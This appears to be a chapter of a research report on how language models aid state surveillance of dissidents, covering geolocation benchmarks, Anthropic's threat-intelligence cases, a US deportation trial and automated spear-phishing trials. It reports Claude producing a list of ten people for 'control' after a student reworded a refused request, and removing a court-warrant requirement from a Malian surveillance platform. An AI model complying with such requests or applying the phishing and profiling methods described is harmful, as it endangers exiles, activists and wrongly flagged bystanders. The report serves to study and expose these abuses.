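For a security service, the most important trait is usually a person's attitude to the government. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell American Republicans from Democrats by their writing on other subjects. They used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

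One non-political text reveals little about its author's politics. On Reddit, GPT-4o reached an F1 of about 61% for such texts, where random guessing would give 50%. But the model also rated its confidence in each answer, and when Lee and colleagues took a majority vote over only each user's highest-confidence texts, F1 rose to about 80%. The same method reached 68.5% on the debating site. Someone who avoids discussing politics may therefore still reveal their views over many posts, even if no single post does.

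Some of the revealing words were openly political, such as "abortion" and "tax". Others were "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Discussions of religion, science and health were more informative than those of sport or fashion.

On single texts, GPT-4o did only slightly better than the best older classifier, scoring 62.4% on Reddit against 57.9%. The more important change is that GPT-4o needed no labelled examples, which could have taken specialists months to prepare for a small exile community writing in a minority language.

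It is unclear how well these results apply to exiles. Lee and colleagues studied only English-language posts by Americans, most of whom were willing to show which side they were on. Exile politics also has finer divisions than two parties, and a single word can distinguish one faction from another. Anthropic found that the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had changed the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A model trained on little of this group's writing could easily miss the difference and treat two rival factions as one.

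### Location from photographs

Background details in a photograph, such as the script on a shop sign, road markings, building styles, soil and vegetation, can reveal where it was taken. Each detail usually fits many places, so a model has to combine them.

In the same set of tests as its protest-movement experiment, Anthropic gave models 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos with the location tags hidden. The models could not use search or any other tool. In a second test, the models had to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from one week of each user's posts, and could search the web under restrictions.

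| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Text: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | not given | not given | 31.0 km |

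A median error of 37 km means that half of the guesses were closer than that, which is often good enough to name the right city. The share of guesses within 1 km matters more for finding a person, because errors of 181 km and 385 km are equally useless for locating someone's home. Kimi K3's share within 1 km is close to Opus 5's, although its median error is twice as large.

Broader world knowledge seems to have helped the better models. One picture showed a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 confused it with a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand.

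People also post more than one picture. If Mythos Preview has a 23.7% chance of placing each picture within 1 km, and the chances are independent, it has a 93% chance of placing at least one of ten pictures that closely. In practice the chances are not independent, because one person's pictures tend to show similar scenes, and the operator still has to work out which of the ten guesses is right. Anthropic had also removed pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups, and a cautious exile may post little else.

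Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. It compares them with the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess a location from Google Street View. These players had a median error of 151 km. They saw different images from the models and could move around in the scene, which should have helped them. But the figure comes from 458 matches described in *PIGEON* (Haas et al., 2023), in which GeoGuessr raised the difficulty with every round. The specialised program that Haas and colleagues built had a median error of 44 km on random Street View locations and did worse in the matches because of the rising difficulty, so the players would probably also have done better than 151 km on ordinary locations.

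Human finalists outperformed AI models in *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, while the human score was equivalent to 70 km. The humans had only a minute per round, but they could use a map, and their score counted the better of the two finalists' guesses each time. The Mythos models were not tested, so we don't know whether they would beat the finalists. Whether a model can beat players of this standard matters less to a police office, which is unlikely to employ any.

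### Location from text

The results for text are much closer together. All six models had a median error between 20 and 31 km, whereas always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gives a median error of 727 km. The posts date from 2010, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorised the collection and found no sign that they had.

At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a street, a venue or a student dormitory. Another 17 had revealed their location only through their dialect or by mentioning things like local radio stations, transit lines and sports teams. Anthropic thinks the remaining 23 were mostly lucky guesses, where a model's answer was a city centre and the user happened to live nearby.

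The 8% is generous because it counts a success if any of the six models was right, and an operator who does not know the answer cannot tell which model is right. But the operator would normally have more than a week of posts, and Anthropic suspects that its search restrictions limited the models' performance. The models often tried to identify users to locate them, even though their task was only to find a home. When one user posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname, two of the models searched for the family in genealogical or surname records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family, but the user lived about 90 km away.

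A consulate can use a location estimate that is off by 20 km to work out which city in its district a critic lives in, or to narrow the list of people who might be behind an anonymous account. The estimate is too imprecise to find the critic's house. Combining types of evidence should make these inferences more accurate. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that models inferred personal details faster and more accurately than human readers in tests on artificial profiles with both posts and pictures.

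### A commercial platform for sorting people

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a product for surveilling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic tracks the case as GTG-54009 and attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. The customers were probably Arabic-speaking and based in the Gulf.

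The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and required it to return the posters' location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The system also divided diaspora users into supporters and opponents of the government. It produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government reports, that broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives.

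Anthropic says the platform was being piloted and found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its product against real people. Those stages include infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into devices, according to a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files that the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on in 2023.

Anthropic does not report how accurate the sorting was. The political labels may have been poor if most people contributed only one or two of the 25 posts, because Lee and colleagues could learn little from a single text. Labeling errors would do limited damage to a summary of public opinion, where some of them cancel out, but they would be a serious problem for a list of opponents.

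### Looking for 1,000 critics among 1,000,000 accounts

Rare targets lower precision here, as they do in account linking. Suppose an agency is looking for 1,000 critics among 1,000,000 accounts, and its system finds 90% of the critics but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- Wrong flags: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
- Precision: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

The list contains eleven people who are not critics for every critic. A laboratory test can easily hide this problem by using equal numbers of critics and other people. If the agency tried the same system on 1,000 of each, it would correctly flag 900 critics and wrongly flag only 10 other people, for a precision of 99%. Lee and colleagues' test groups were split almost evenly.

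The assumed error rates are also optimistic. An F1 of 80% on evenly split groups corresponds to misclassifying roughly 20% of each group. With those error rates, the system would flag 800 of the critics and 199,800 other people, so its precision (the share of flagged people who are critics) would be 0.4%. To reach 90% precision while still finding 900 critics, the agency would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000.

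A careful agency would have an analyst read the 10,890 flagged accounts to check them. Flagging cuts the number of accounts to read by 99% and misses only a tenth of the critics. At the pace of the human readers in Staab and colleagues' test, about 13 minutes per profile, one analyst could read the flagged accounts in some 2,300 hours, a little over a year's work. Reading all million would take more than a hundred years. Citations like those in *GraphProfiler* would make the checking even faster.

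The agency could also run a second automated check. If this had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 810 critics and about 100 other people would remain, and precision would be 89%. But a model that misread a joke the first time will probably misread it again, so the second check has to use different evidence, such as travel records or reports from informers, which a state is more likely to have than a private snooper. An Iranian unit in Anthropic's surveillance cases used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor, a list short enough for people to check.

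A careless agency would act on all 10,890 names, perhaps because its officers have a quota to fill or take the computer's confidence rating at face value. It also has less reason to check for errors if it only plans to add people to a watchlist or send them threatening messages, which takes very little work. Questioning all of them would take a large police force, so errors would waste officers' time.

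The people wrongly flagged would tend to be those who write like critics, such as journalists who quote critics, people who study the region, or relatives who share critics' vocabulary and worries. Some may first learn of the mistake when the police visit their parents.

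## Dossiers and watchlists inside security agencies

An officer deciding whether to visit someone's parents has usually read a file on that person rather than the person's posts. The file gives the person's name and details, the reason they matter to the agency, and often a recommended action. Analysts have usually written these files to a template so that superiors can read many of them quickly. A language model is well suited to this work because it can read sources in several languages, sort the contents under the right headings and keep to the official style however much material it is given.

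In five of Anthropic's surveillance cases from January to July 2026, security agencies, or people who seem to have worked for them, used Claude to write dossiers and watchlists or to build the systems that produce and store them.

| Operation | Input | Output | Volume | People still involved | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-affairs desk, China (GTG-14020) | Social media and other sources in several languages | Dossiers, "clue reports", daily digests | Thousands of investigations a month | One operator with four streams of work | An operation aligned with the government; no confidence level |
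| Police and state security, China (GTG-14021) | Posts, a government database, civil society websites | Daily reports, profiles of activists, a list of people to "control" | One report a day; 10 people on the list | A police analyst, a police academy student, a bureau's staff | People linked to city-level security bodies; no confidence level |
| Briefing contractor, China (GTG-14022) | Foreign news and social media | Briefings with sensitivity scores and recommended actions | 15 to more than 30 articles a day | Very few, once the system was running | A contractor with government clients; medium confidence |
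| Two security units, Iran (GTG-34007) | 155,216 tweets; the code of a case-management system | A list of 39 accounts; surveillance software | 6,388 people profiled in a year, by one unit's own claim | Staff in seven departments and in provincial offices | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies; high confidence |
| Consultant, Mali (GTG-50027) | Requests for software | A platform that writes a dossier on any phone number | About 25 million SIM cards covered | One consultant; officers who enter the numbers | Probably a consultant to the state intelligence service |

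### A desk for religious affairs

The religious-affairs desk followed Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, Tibetan Buddhist groups, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Some of the people on file were private citizens, including one who taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

The operator drew on Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo and foreign ones such as X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Claude translated and summarised the material and wrote it up in Chinese under the headings of an internal template. The headings covered the person's China-related activities, any scandals, and *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles". The Communist Party's United Front Work Department, which co-opts or pressures groups the party sees as a threat to unity, uses this word for anything that gives it leverage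 over someone.

The template probably affects what ends up in the file, because someone with an empty box marked "grab handles" has to find something to put in it, even when a biographer would have run out of facts and stopped. A language model may be worse, since models tend to complete a form even when they have little evidence. Anthropic does not say how accurate the dossiers were, or why the desk also collected floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings.

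In the overview of its surveillance cases, Anthropic says that the unit once had many teams of analysts and now consists of a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its detailed account of the same case is more modest. One operator does the work of one team, and Anthropic gives no monthly figure. It doesn't explain how it knows the unit's earlier size, which it may have learned from the users. It also doesn't define an investigation, which could be a full dossier or a paragraph in a daily digest.

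"Thousands" means at least 2,000. One person working 176 hours a month would have about five minutes for each of 2,000 investigations, enough to skim the text and forward it but not to open the sources. Ten people would have nearly an hour for each. The human experts whom Chen and colleagues tested needed 18 minutes to compile a short profile, so an office of ten could have written 2,000 short profiles a month without AI if the sources were in a language they could read. How much labour Claude saved therefore depends on how many people work in the office, which Anthropic does not say.

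Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He says officials are "effectively automating parts of the job". The religious-affairs desk fits this description, because China was watching all these communities long before it had language models. But Klein is talking about groups. Within a group, an office that can write thousands of files can reach people like the college teacher, who would hardly have justified a week of an analyst's time. This may already have happened, though nobody outside the unit knows whether its former analysts kept files on such people too.

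### Ten people for "control"

The GTG-14021 case covers three users or groups of users in the local Chinese security apparatus. All three worked on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to collect posts through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. The unit also tracked a well-known account abroad that republishes protest footage and censored news from China. Through the database, the agent had access to state records that agents in academic experiments lack.

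A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and civil society organisations abroad. Its software visited a fixed list of websites before each briefing, and Claude wrote up the results in the government's format. The bureau also asked for details of upcoming events, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case because they resemble the scouting that comes before an operation on the ground, though it does not report that any such operation followed.

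The bureau then wrote up its method as a manual on using AI. Before that, the briefings may have depended on one or two officers who knew how to get good results from the model, and could have stopped when those officers changed jobs. With a manual, an officer who has never used a language model can take over the work, and another bureau can copy the method.

A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability report. Claude refused at first but complied after the student reworded the request. The report named 10 private citizens in China and sorted them into categories of "control": stopping them from taking a grievance to higher authorities, summoning them for a coercive talk, or closely monitoring their movements and communications. Claude thus proposed what the state should do to each person, while most of the other files in these cases only describe a person and leave that decision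 to an official.

It is unclear what became of the list. Anthropic calls the person who made it a student in one place and a "police academic" in another, and the list may have been an exercise that no police station received. The names were probably in the material that person supplied, in which case the model sorted people the authorities already knew about.

In the briefing contractor's system, Claude scored each item by political sensitivity, replaced terms the authorities dislike ("Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities"), and wrote a briefing for officials. Some briefings also recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out. They covered labour and student activists, ethnic minorities, religious organisations and politicians in Taiwan, among others.

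One person could read all fifteen to thirty articles a day. The contractor saved on a translator, an editor who knows the approved vocabulary, and someone to do the formatting. Anthropic says the operation showed no novel capabilities and was notable for how thoroughly it had become part of office routine. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had compared the sensitivity scores, which look like measurements, with the judgement of an experienced official.

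### Case files in Iran

The two Iranian units shared no staff or code, but both worked on the same central case-management system. A person's file lists their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". Provincial units feed information into the system, so an officer in one city can presumably see what a colleague in another has written.

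One unit belongs to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the country. The organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That figure covers all of its work, so it does not measure what AI achieved. Anthropic saw the organisation's staff use Claude mainly to build a web interface for the case files and to analyse tweets. A nationwide organisation could also easily compile that many profiles, an average of 17 or 18 a day, by hand.

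The analysis of tweets is better evidence of what the model contributed. The unit ran a social-network analysis on 155,216 tweets and identified the 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. (Anthropic's overview gives the number of posts as "hundreds of thousands", which overstates the figure in its own case study.) Social-network analysis maps who replies to, mentions or reposts whom to find the accounts that many others gather around. The technique is decades older than language models, but it used to require a programmer and someone who could interpret the results, and Claude could do both jobs.

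If the unit chose accounts by their connections, it avoided much of the problem of false matches that comes with searching for rare targets. An account that hundreds of government opponents repost is unlikely to belong to an uninvolved person, although it may belong to a journalist. The method would miss quiet critics with few followers. Anyone who follows Iranian exile politics closely probably knew the 39 accounts already, so the analysis may have saved the unit time but added little to what it knew.

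The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude in place of an engineering department. It built software that matched phone numbers and messenger accounts to real identities, a browser extension that secretly collected users' identities from social networks, and a program for mass reporting on Telegram. Officers elsewhere then used these tools to profile people. Claude refused requests that openly mentioned profiling but agreed to many of the programming tasks.

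Anthropic is highly confident in its attribution, partly because it found evidence that the units were carrying out assignments from senior Iranian officials. The units also vetted candidates for official positions, so an error in someone's file might keep them from getting a job even if the police never contact them.

### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

In Mali, a consultant probably based in the capital, Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to develop a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators. Claude wrote no dossiers, but Anthropic says it was the "primary engineering workforce" for the platform. i-Soon, by comparison, had dozens of technical staff to build and run its products.

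The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who has switched SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match a person against the national biometric register. When an officer enters a phone number, a language model on the agency's own computers writes a dossier about the person who uses it.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely. Having to persuade a judge had limited surveillance, much as the cost of analysts had. Without those limits, producing a dossier takes about as much effort as typing a phone number.

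The description of one person with a subscription replacing a workforce needs some qualification. Other people must have been involved, because connecting a platform to three telephone networks takes permissions and equipment that no language model can supply. Anthropic does not report how many dossiers officers have requested or how reliable the dossiers are. It mentions that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society, but it does not connect any of these cases to the platform.

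Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped further development with Claude. But the platform is still running because it doesn't depend on Claude or any other company's online service.

### What an AI company can see

All five cases come from Anthropic's observation of its own users. The company could read the templates, the manual and the list of ten names as the users worked on them, while researchers who study such agencies usually have to wait for a leak like i-Soon's. But Anthropic cannot see what happened after a user copied the text into another program, so it doesn't know whether a supervisor read a particular briefing or whether the police summoned any of the ten people. Outsiders cannot read the conversations and have to trust Anthropic's summary.

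The selection of cases is a bigger problem for estimating how common this is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel examples it found, not typical misuse. Five such cases could turn up whether nearly every security service works this way or most have tried it and lost interest. The company can also report only the users it has caught. Klein told Axios that some actors moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too much trouble to use. If many do so, the number of cases in such reports could fall while surveillance grows.

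Many of the figures come from people with a reason to exaggerate. A unit that reports to a ministry wants to look productive, and a contractor wants to win the next tender. An AI company has mixed incentives, because a dramatic case makes its investigators look vigilant and its models look powerful, but also shows that its safeguards failed. Anthropic published several failures, including the student's list, which makes its account more credible than if it had reported only successes.

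OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 contain earlier cases, most of them less advanced. In February the company described users who had ChatGPT write sales material and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in Western countries. The tool apparently ran on another developer's model. In October OpenAI described users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies who wanted help with proposals. One was for a system to search social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another was for comparing travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk.

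A proposal is good evidence of what an official wants, but many government software projects never get past the proposal stage. By 2026 Anthropic was seeing daily reports go to supervisors. Agencies may have moved from planning to routine use within a year, but the difference could also arise because the two companies have different users and each chose which cases to publish.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, provide evidence that does not rely on an AI company's account. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who drew attention to the documents in August 2025, say GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy disputes how the researchers and the press have described its work. Legislators have public records and large staffs, so a file on one is much easier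 to compile, and probably less dangerous to its subject, than a file on an exile whose parents live in Xinjiang.

### Five thousand names in the United States

Unlike the evidence above, a trial in Boston includes an official explaining under oath how long it takes to produce a dossier. In early 2025 the US government began to investigate foreign students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests, aiming to cancel their visas or deport them. The path from a list of names to a file and then to a decision is much the same as in transnational repression, although this case falls outside that term because the government was acting against people on its own territory. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) sued, and officials had to testify in July 2025.

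Peter Hatch, an assistant director of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), runs its intelligence office. The agency normally deals with matters such as smuggling and terrorism. In early March 2025, according to the court's findings in *Deportation Ruling* (2025), his superiors told him to review everyone listed by Canary Mission, a website that profiles more than 5,000 people whom it accuses of hostility to Israel, Jews or the United States. Hatch had never heard of the website, and in almost six years in the job he had never been asked to review protest activity.

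Hatch's regular staff could not cope with so many names. Within about a week he assembled a "Tiger Team", an internal term for a group that works fast on one task, by taking analysts away from counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade units. Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Used a Transnational Crime Unit to Secretly Target Pro-Palestinian Campus* reports that there were about ten of them. Hatch had no fixed deadline, but he testified that he could not have told his superiors that a few analysts would need six months. Five analysts would work roughly 5,000 hours in that time, or one hour per name.

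The team also saved time by writing fewer reports. HSI normally prepared a "report of analysis", its term for a dossier, on everyone it reviewed. Because there were so many names, Hatch's analysts wrote reports only on people who had engaged in protests, who made up less than 5% of the list. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) puts the number at about 200. This is unusually direct evidence that the cost of labour protects people. The government was willing to go through a list of 5,000 people, but more than nine in ten of them have no dossier from this exercise, in large part because there were too few analysts to write one.

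The reports then went to HSI's National Security Division, whose head, Andre Watson, signed letters referring people to the State Department. Watson testified that he had never declined to refer a case, according to the Knight Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates* (2025), a summary by lawyers for the plaintiffs. At the State Department, the senior consular official John Armstrong could revoke visas himself, but for permanent residents he sent a memo to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Armstrong said he had reviewed 15 to 20 memos recommending action against student protesters.

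An HSI report could lead to an arrest within two days. HSI issued its report on Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate and permanent resident, on 6 March 2025. Watson signed the referral letter on 7 March, and agents arrested Khalil on 8 March.

Human review, the usual remedy for errors in automated files, helped very little here, even though people reviewed the files at several stages. Hatch testified that his analysts only look for indicators and do not judge whether someone supports terrorism. Watson's letters relied on the analysts' reports, and AAUP argues that they presented unverified accusations from Canary Mission as fact. A State Department memo on Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article for a student newspaper, noted that Homeland Security had provided no evidence of any antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting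 a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation of her visa.

Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian protest. He found that the policy's purpose was to chill such speech. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered a measure to help members of the plaintiff associations challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that measure for now.

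The government rejects this account, and Armstrong denied at trial that any ideological deportation policy existed. Rubio has argued that a 1952 immigration law allows the government to deport noncitizens whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The government appealed in February 2026. AAUP also appealed, seeking an injunction that Young did not grant, and maintains that the government does not explicitly contest his findings of fact. Both sides have filed their briefs and are waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), another federal court agreed with the plaintiffs that the provisions the government relies on to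 cancel student visas and begin deportations are unconstitutional.

AI's role is much less clear. Hatch described work by analysts, and the names came from websites and senior officials. But on 6 March 2025, the day HSI issued its report on Khalil, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quoted State Department officials on a separate effort called "Catch and Revoke", which would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. A week earlier, the department had sent a cable of the same name to more than 200 diplomatic posts, instructing officers to monitor visa holders and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. By May, according to an updated cable, revocations had at least doubled from the year before. The increase is weak evidence of AI's effect, because officers also had orders to be stricter.

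Three labour unions have challenged the online monitoring itself. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the online speech of millions of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, the government argues that the unions have no standing, meaning they have not shown the kind of injury needed to sue.

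An agent could have removed the limit Hatch's team ran into, whether or not the government used AI in 2025. The two more accurate versions of Chen and colleagues' profiling agent took 5 and 21 minutes per person, so ten copies running day and night would have finished all 5,000 names in two to seven days. Each profile also contained about six or seven false statements, or around 30,000 across 5,000 profiles. The officials, who relied on one another's work, would probably have passed most of them on.

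## Contacting a target under a false identity

A dossier compiled from a distance contains only what someone has posted or recorded. To learn what an exile says in private, or who sends them news from home, an agency usually has to get into their accounts or get someone to talk. Both often begin with a message from someone using an invented identity or posing as a friend.

### What contact yields and what it used to take

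The sender of a message under a false identity may want to recruit the recipient as an informant, get a password, install spyware or learn the names of other people. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a malicious link or give away a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person.

Taking over one person's account can expose the messages of everyone who has written to them, however careful those people were. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operator, tracked as GTG-20006, who used AI throughout a hacking campaign. The operator took over victims' WhatsApp accounts and copied their Russian and Ukrainian conversations in bulk without the victims noticing. At least two of the targets were former high-level Ukrainian officials.

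Fake accounts can also reach targets through private groups. According to the S2T brochure mentioned earlier, accounts that get into a chat group collect its member list, and the members then receive phishing messages. The operator whom Anthropic linked to S2T had Claude write posts in four languages for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. The operator also had more than 255 artificial accounts, apparently kept for later use.

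Contacting a target under a false identity used to require several skills at once. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes manual spear phishing as effective but slow, because the attacker has to understand manipulation, gather intelligence about the target and know their native language. Knowledge of the target's friends was especially valuable. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) cites an early experiment in which phishing emails that impersonated a friend succeeded more than four times as often as conventional ones.

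Language barriers used to protect whole countries from deceptive messages. Fraudulent emails in Japanese, for example, were easy to recognise because the Japanese was unnatural. Miyamoto and colleagues report an analysis by the security company Proofpoint of about 240 million fraudulent emails from May 2025, more than 80% of which targeted Japanese speakers. Proofpoint attributes this largely to generative AI. Smaller languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan may still offer some protection, since models are trained on much less text in them, but none of the trials below tested one.

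### The first measurement

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could carry out every step of spear phishing, from researching the target to sending the email. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their university and field. An agent running on GPT-4o then searched the web for each target, usually read two to five sources, and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email with a link.

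The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The agent produced an accurate and useful profile for 88% of the targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little information, and for the remaining 4% it described someone else.

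To estimate the labour saved, the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets. Researching each target took about 23 minutes and writing the email took 10. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes. The fully automated version needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

The experts in the experiment wrote a single email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent it to everyone in their group. So the AI matched a well-chosen mass email to people at universities. The experiment did not test emails that take an expert 34 minutes each, so it doesn't show that a four-cent email works as well as one of those. The groups were also small. With 25 people, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

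### A trial with 7,700 university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison. The researchers worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff fake phishing emails as training. Their system started with only an email address. It searched for the address, extracted what the top five pages said about its owner, wrote a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and composed an email. It used only small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware.

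For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior security researcher wrote the emails instead, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Of the 99 emails that arrived, 24 got a click (24.2%). The AI's personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%, and generic emails, the same for every recipient, averaged 3.9%.

The AI's emails cost about three cents and took 45 seconds each, whereas the researcher spent nearly twelve hours on 100, or about seven minutes each. A criminal who needs a few passwords from a large organisation would therefore choose the AI. But an agency that wants one particular exile would readily spend seven minutes of an expert's time to more than double its chance of success, so automation saves less here than the price per email suggests. The agency could have the AI try again, and three independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, would give a 27% chance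 of at least one success, but each failure may put the target on guard.

The researcher also knew the language and customs of German universities. A police officer writing to a stranger on another continent might do much worse than 24%, and would gain more from a model's help.

Several features of the trial probably held the click rates down. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and many had taken part in earlier ones. The local models also wrote worse profiles than ChatGPT in a small trial. The university let the emails bypass its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

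### A week of conversation

Recruiting someone or getting them to reveal their contacts can take weeks of chatting, whereas a phishing email needs only one click. Romance scams require similar patience. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked workers, for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust. Managers took over once a victim was ready to hand over money.

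The researchers then tested whether an agent could build trust with a target. They asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, without telling them that one was an AI. The agent summarised each day's conversation to keep its story consistent, and it sometimes wrote first. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, which one described as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

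The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so experienced scammers would probably have done better. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps. Still, the experiment shows that models from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week, a task that i-Soon's staff had to do one target at a time.

In the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider mentioned using ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate, polish their style and draft replies. A few compounds were testing greater automation, but none had automated the whole trust-building period, mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. A security ministry has to pay its linguists, so a model may be the cheaper option there.

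### Whether personal detail makes the difference

If personal detail makes deceptive messages work, the dossiers described in the previous section could also help produce better lures. The phishing trials only partly support the idea that it does. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the email that experts wrote for people in universities generally did as well as the emails that AI wrote after researching each recipient. However, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said the personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

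Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74, but their main comparison exaggerates the effect. Personalised emails could only go to people with some public information about them, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. The few hundred people with public information who received generic emails clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails.

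| Public information about the recipient | Personalised, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not possible | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with publicly available information, the personalised emails got about one and a half times as many clicks as the AI's generic survey invitation and about twice as many as the hand-written generic email about a password. These ratios are rough because each generic figure for this group comes from only about 100 people. The emails also differed in subject, and a conference invitation may attract more clicks than a survey invitation even if it contains nothing personal.

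Surprisingly, the people with the most public information were the hardest to fool (last row). Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles until the personal details got lost. But the emails to this group contained 17% of the words in the profile, against 18% for the other emails, so I would not put much weight on this explanation alone.

People with long public records may be warier of strangers who write to them. If so, prominent exiles would be harder to deceive than the average click rate suggests.

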